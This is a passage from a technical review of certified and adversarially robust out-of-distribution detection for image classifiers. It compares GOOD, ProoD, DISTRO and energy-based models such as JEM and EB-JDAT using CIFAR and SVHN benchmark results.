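$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

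If there are ten classes and the limit between each pair is 1, the cap on confidence is $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 23%. One GOOD network had a cap of 22.7% around a photograph of a chimpanzee, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty.

The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on ID images plus a penalty on the largest $u_{kl}$ around each outlier. Early in training, the $u_{kl}$ values can be orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so the penalty uses their logarithm and the budget grows gradually to 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

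Capping confidence on every outlier causes a problem on CIFAR-10. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which includes pictures of cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 classes even after filtering. A cap on an unlabelled cat conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, which rewards confidence in "cat", and the network can satisfy the cap only by becoming less confident about CIFAR-10's own cats too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore sort the outliers in each batch by worst-case loss and cap only the share with the lowest values. For the rest, they penalise confidence only at the image itself, not in the region around it.

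| Share of outliers capped | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, guaranteed (%) | SVHN, AUROC (%) | SVHN, guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 97.1 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 88.5 | 90.3 | 11.8 | 95.9 | 15.8 |
| 40% | 89.5 | 89.6 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 24.9 |
| 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 94.0 | 38.0 |
| 100% | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

Clean accuracy shows no trend, so the caps trade ordinary detection against guaranteed detection. Raising the share of capped outliers from 40% to 80% is worthwhile, especially on SVHN, where guaranteed AUROC rises by 13 points and ordinary AUROC falls by little more than one. Capping the last fifth lowers ordinary AUROC by 15 points or more on both sets. Even a guarantee of 42.3% has some value, since plain outlier exposure fell to 11.0% on CIFAR-100 under an actual attack.

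The caps did not lower accuracy, since the same network also reached 90.1% with ordinary training. Accuracy is lost because useful bounds require a shallower network than an ordinary ResNet-18, which reaches about 95%. Certifying labels lowers accuracy far more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a network trained with interval bounds to keep its labels unchanged under perturbations of up to 2/255, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.2%.

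Guarantees can be strong when the outliers clearly differ from the ID images. With SVHN as the ID dataset, all outliers capped and a budget of 0.03, GOOD classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly and had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100.

The guarantee does not cover ID→OOD attacks or attacks that change the predicted label. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of 0.23% for a GOOD network under AutoAttack at 8/255. The caps also apply to one image at a time, so a low cap around one chimpanzee image does not ensure a low cap around another.

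### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided the restriction on architecture by splitting the work. Their method, ProoD, trains a small five-layer discriminator with interval bounds to estimate the probability $d(x)$ that an image is ID. A separate ResNet-18, trained with outlier exposure, gives class probabilities $q_y(x)$. The combined output for $K$ classes is

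$$p_y(x) = d(x)\,q_y(x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{K}$$

Suppose an attacker makes the ResNet 100% confident in "cat", but the discriminator's bound keeps $d(x)$ at or below 0.2. With ten classes, the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%. The formula never changes which class has the highest confidence, so adding the discriminator to a finished classifier does not change its accuracy.

The discriminator is a poor detector by itself, with an AUROC of 62.9% on unmodified CIFAR-100 images. It also tends to give ID images low values, because it is trained as if ID images and outliers were equally common. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant to its output before training the ResNet. On CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of "ID" by about 20. Adding the constant preserves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee.

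They also attached a discriminator to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from RobustBench, so the two kinds of protection can be compared directly. The attacks in the table change only OOD images, by at most 0.01.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: no attack / attacked / guaranteed (%) | SVHN: no attack / attacked / guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.91 | 91.1 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
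| GOOD, 80% capped, retrained | 87.39 | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4 |
| ProoD | 94.99 | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.35 | 82.7 / 75.3 / 0.0 | 90.0 / 84.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained, with discriminator | 87.35 | 82.9 / 75.6 / 14.3 | 90.4 / 84.5 / 17.9 |

ProoD is as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, which reached 95.01%, and on unmodified images it detects about as well as outlier exposure. But under attack, the adversarially trained network's detection is almost 30 points better. That network also classifies 58.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at 8/255, whereas ProoD's classifications are as vulnerable as an ordinary network's. Someone who can accept losing 7.6 points of clean accuracy gets much more protection from adversarial training, but no proof that a better attack would fail.

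That proof has some value because attack results are unreliable here. Both groups used CIFAR-100 to test the original GOOD network with 80% of outliers capped. The first group's attack lowered the AUROC to 48.2% and the second group's only to 63.9%, but their guaranteed AUROCs were nearly the same, at 42.3% and 42.5%.

ProoD's guarantee helps little at a fixed threshold. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the guaranteed FPR95 is 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on SVHN, and real attacks came within 0.2 points of both. The combined classifier's confidence on its least certain ID images is so low that nearly every attacked OOD image can score higher.

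The method also weakens with more classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, clean accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the ordinary network's, but guaranteed AUROC was only 17.3% against CIFAR-10 and 19.7% against SVHN. On Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are all animals, guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft.

### Removing the attack with a diffusion model

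ProoD leaves the labels unprotected, and DISTRO, the method of Franco and colleagues, tries to fix this without adversarial training. It puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, which drowns out part of any adversarial perturbation.
2. Remove the noise with a single step of the diffusion model.
3. Classify the cleaned image.
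4. Run ProoD's discriminator on the original image and combine the two outputs as before.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.47%, almost the same as ProoD's 95.46% in these tests. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 2.69% to 73.34% at 2/255, and from zero to 27.14% at 8/255. The 27.14% is well below what adversarial training achieves, and it may be too high, because the added noise makes gradients less reliable. Franco and colleagues ran both the standard AutoAttack and a version meant for random defences, and kept the lower result.

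DISTRO also improves detection when an attacker alters OOD images by up to 0.01. Mean AUROC rose from 64.22% to 83.24% across OOD sets that include random noise and cropped and resized LSUN. When Franco and colleagues retrained both methods on the same architecture and outliers, it rose only from 64.61% to 71.70%. The guaranteed ℓ∞ figure did not improve, because it comes from the discriminator alone.

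They report a much higher guaranteed AUROC for the ℓ2 norm, 88.97%, but it is not a worst-case AUROC for any fixed budget. It comes from randomised smoothing, which averages the classifier's output over many noisy copies of an image. If the top class has an average probability $p$ above one half, their theorem limits the confidence nearby to

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At $p$ = 0.6 the limit is 0.80, but above about 0.66 it exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The radius it covers also differs from image to image. Images with $p$ at or below one half get a score of zero, as if no attacker could raise their confidence. An uncertain OOD image therefore counts as safely rejected when the method has proved nothing about it.

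### A classifier that is also a density

A model of what training images look like might help with both problems at once. OOD images should be improbable under it, and so should adversarial examples, if they lie where the network has seen little data. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that an ordinary classifier's logits already define such a model:

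$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} e^{z_i(x)}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the density sum to one over all possible images. Nobody can compute it, but it is the same for every image, so it does not affect their ranking. The logarithm of the sum is the energy score introduced earlier. The energy is the negative of that score, so probable images have low energy.

Cross-entropy alone does not train this density, because it ignores the overall level of the logits. The joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues therefore maximises $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$. The first term is ordinary classification. For the second, the trainer raises the density of training images and lowers that of images drawn from the model itself. To draw one, it starts from noise or an earlier sample and takes 20 steps of

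$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log \sum_i e^{z_i(x^t)} + \text{noise}$$

This resembles adversarial training, in which PGD also follows gradients to find images that the network then learns to treat differently. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) describes both procedures in one probabilistic framework.

On CIFAR-10, JEM had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, against 95.8% for an ordinary WideResNet. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM without batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations. Removing it from the ordinary network lowered that network's accuracy to 93.6%, so most of the gap comes from this change rather than from modelling the density.

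Their detection results, measured in AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, were mixed. CelebA contains photographs of faces. Glow is a generative model with no classifier. The gradient score is higher when the log density changes slowly around an image.

| Network and score | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| JEM, MSP | 89 | 87 | 79 |
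| JEM, log density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, gradient of log density | 83 | 82 | 79 |
| Glow, log density | 5 | 55 | 57 |

Density was JEM's weakest score on all three sets. On SVHN, it still did far better than Glow's density, which was nearly always higher for SVHN's house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. With MSP as the score, JEM clearly beat the ordinary network only on faces. Grathwohl and colleagues did not test the detector against adversarial attacks.

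JEM resisted PGD better than an ordinary network, particularly when it moved the attacked image a few sampling steps towards higher density before classifying it. It was still less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation budgets. Training also diverged regularly and had to be restarted with different settings.

### Adding adversarial training to the density

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured how much an attack changes an image's energy. The average difference was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for JEM and 1.01 for TRADES. They concluded that a robust generative classifier should give original and attacked images similar energies. Their method, EB-JDAT, adds a third objective to the density term and to cross-entropy on attacked images:

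$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \big(E_\theta(\tilde{x}) - E_\theta(x)\big)\right]$$

The attack moves an image $x$ in five steps to a nearby $\tilde{x}$ with high energy, and training then lowers the energy at $\tilde{x}$. The next table compares EB-JDAT with earlier energy-based classifiers on CIFAR-10. JEM++ and SADAJEM are faster, more stable versions of JEM, while JEAT and WEAT combine energy models with adversarial training.

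| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90 | 4.28 |
| JEM++ | 93.73 | 41.06 |
| SADAJEM | 96.03 | 29.63 |
| JEAT | 85.16 | 28.43 |
| WEAT | 83.36 | 49.02 |
| EB-JDAT, built on JEM++ | 90.37 | 64.61 |
| EB-JDAT, built on SADAJEM | 90.39 | 66.30 |

SADAJEM is about as accurate as the ordinary network in these experiments, which reached 96.10%, so modelling the data need not lower accuracy. EB-JDAT is 5.7 points less accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 68.35% and its robust accuracy is 35.63%. On CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT is also about two points less accurate and one point less robust than DM-AT on the same architecture, but it needs no synthetic images.

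The energy terms explain little of this result. Trained with only the cross-entropy loss on attacked images, the JEM++ version of EB-JDAT reached 88.95% clean and 62.96% robust accuracy before training collapsed at epoch 41. LAS-AWP, the most robust conventional defence in the same comparison, reached 55.52% robust accuracy. Most of EB-JDAT's lead must therefore come from another part of the training recipe. The energy terms prevented the collapse and added about 1.5 points to both clean and robust accuracy.

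The robust accuracy also needs to be checked with an attack designed for this network. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of misleading gradients and found that accuracy fell as expected with larger budgets and more attack steps. But FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, left accuracy at 90.52%, so it found almost no adversarial examples. The other attacks changed the predicted labels of about a quarter of the images within the same budget, so FAB must have failed for some reason other than the network's robustness. The other attacks may have missed adversarial examples too.

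Computing demands still limit these models. Jiang and colleagues tested ImageNet only on 100 classes at 64 × 64 pixels, where EB-JDAT reached 63.02% clean and 32.40% robust accuracy. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) describes sampling as a bottleneck for JEM. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a separately trained generator.

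Jiang and colleagues report no OOD detection results, with or without attacks. The small energy difference between original and attacked images suggests that an attacker would struggle to make EB-JDAT reject familiar images by their energy. It is not evidence about OOD images, which the training never includes, and JEM's density was a poor detector even without an attack. A first test would take little work because the code is public. One could score EB-JDAT with MSP and energy on CIFAR-100, SVHN and the other usual sets, then attack each score to make familiar images look OOD and OOD images look familiar. Running the same test on the version without energy terms would show whether modelling the data helps detection.
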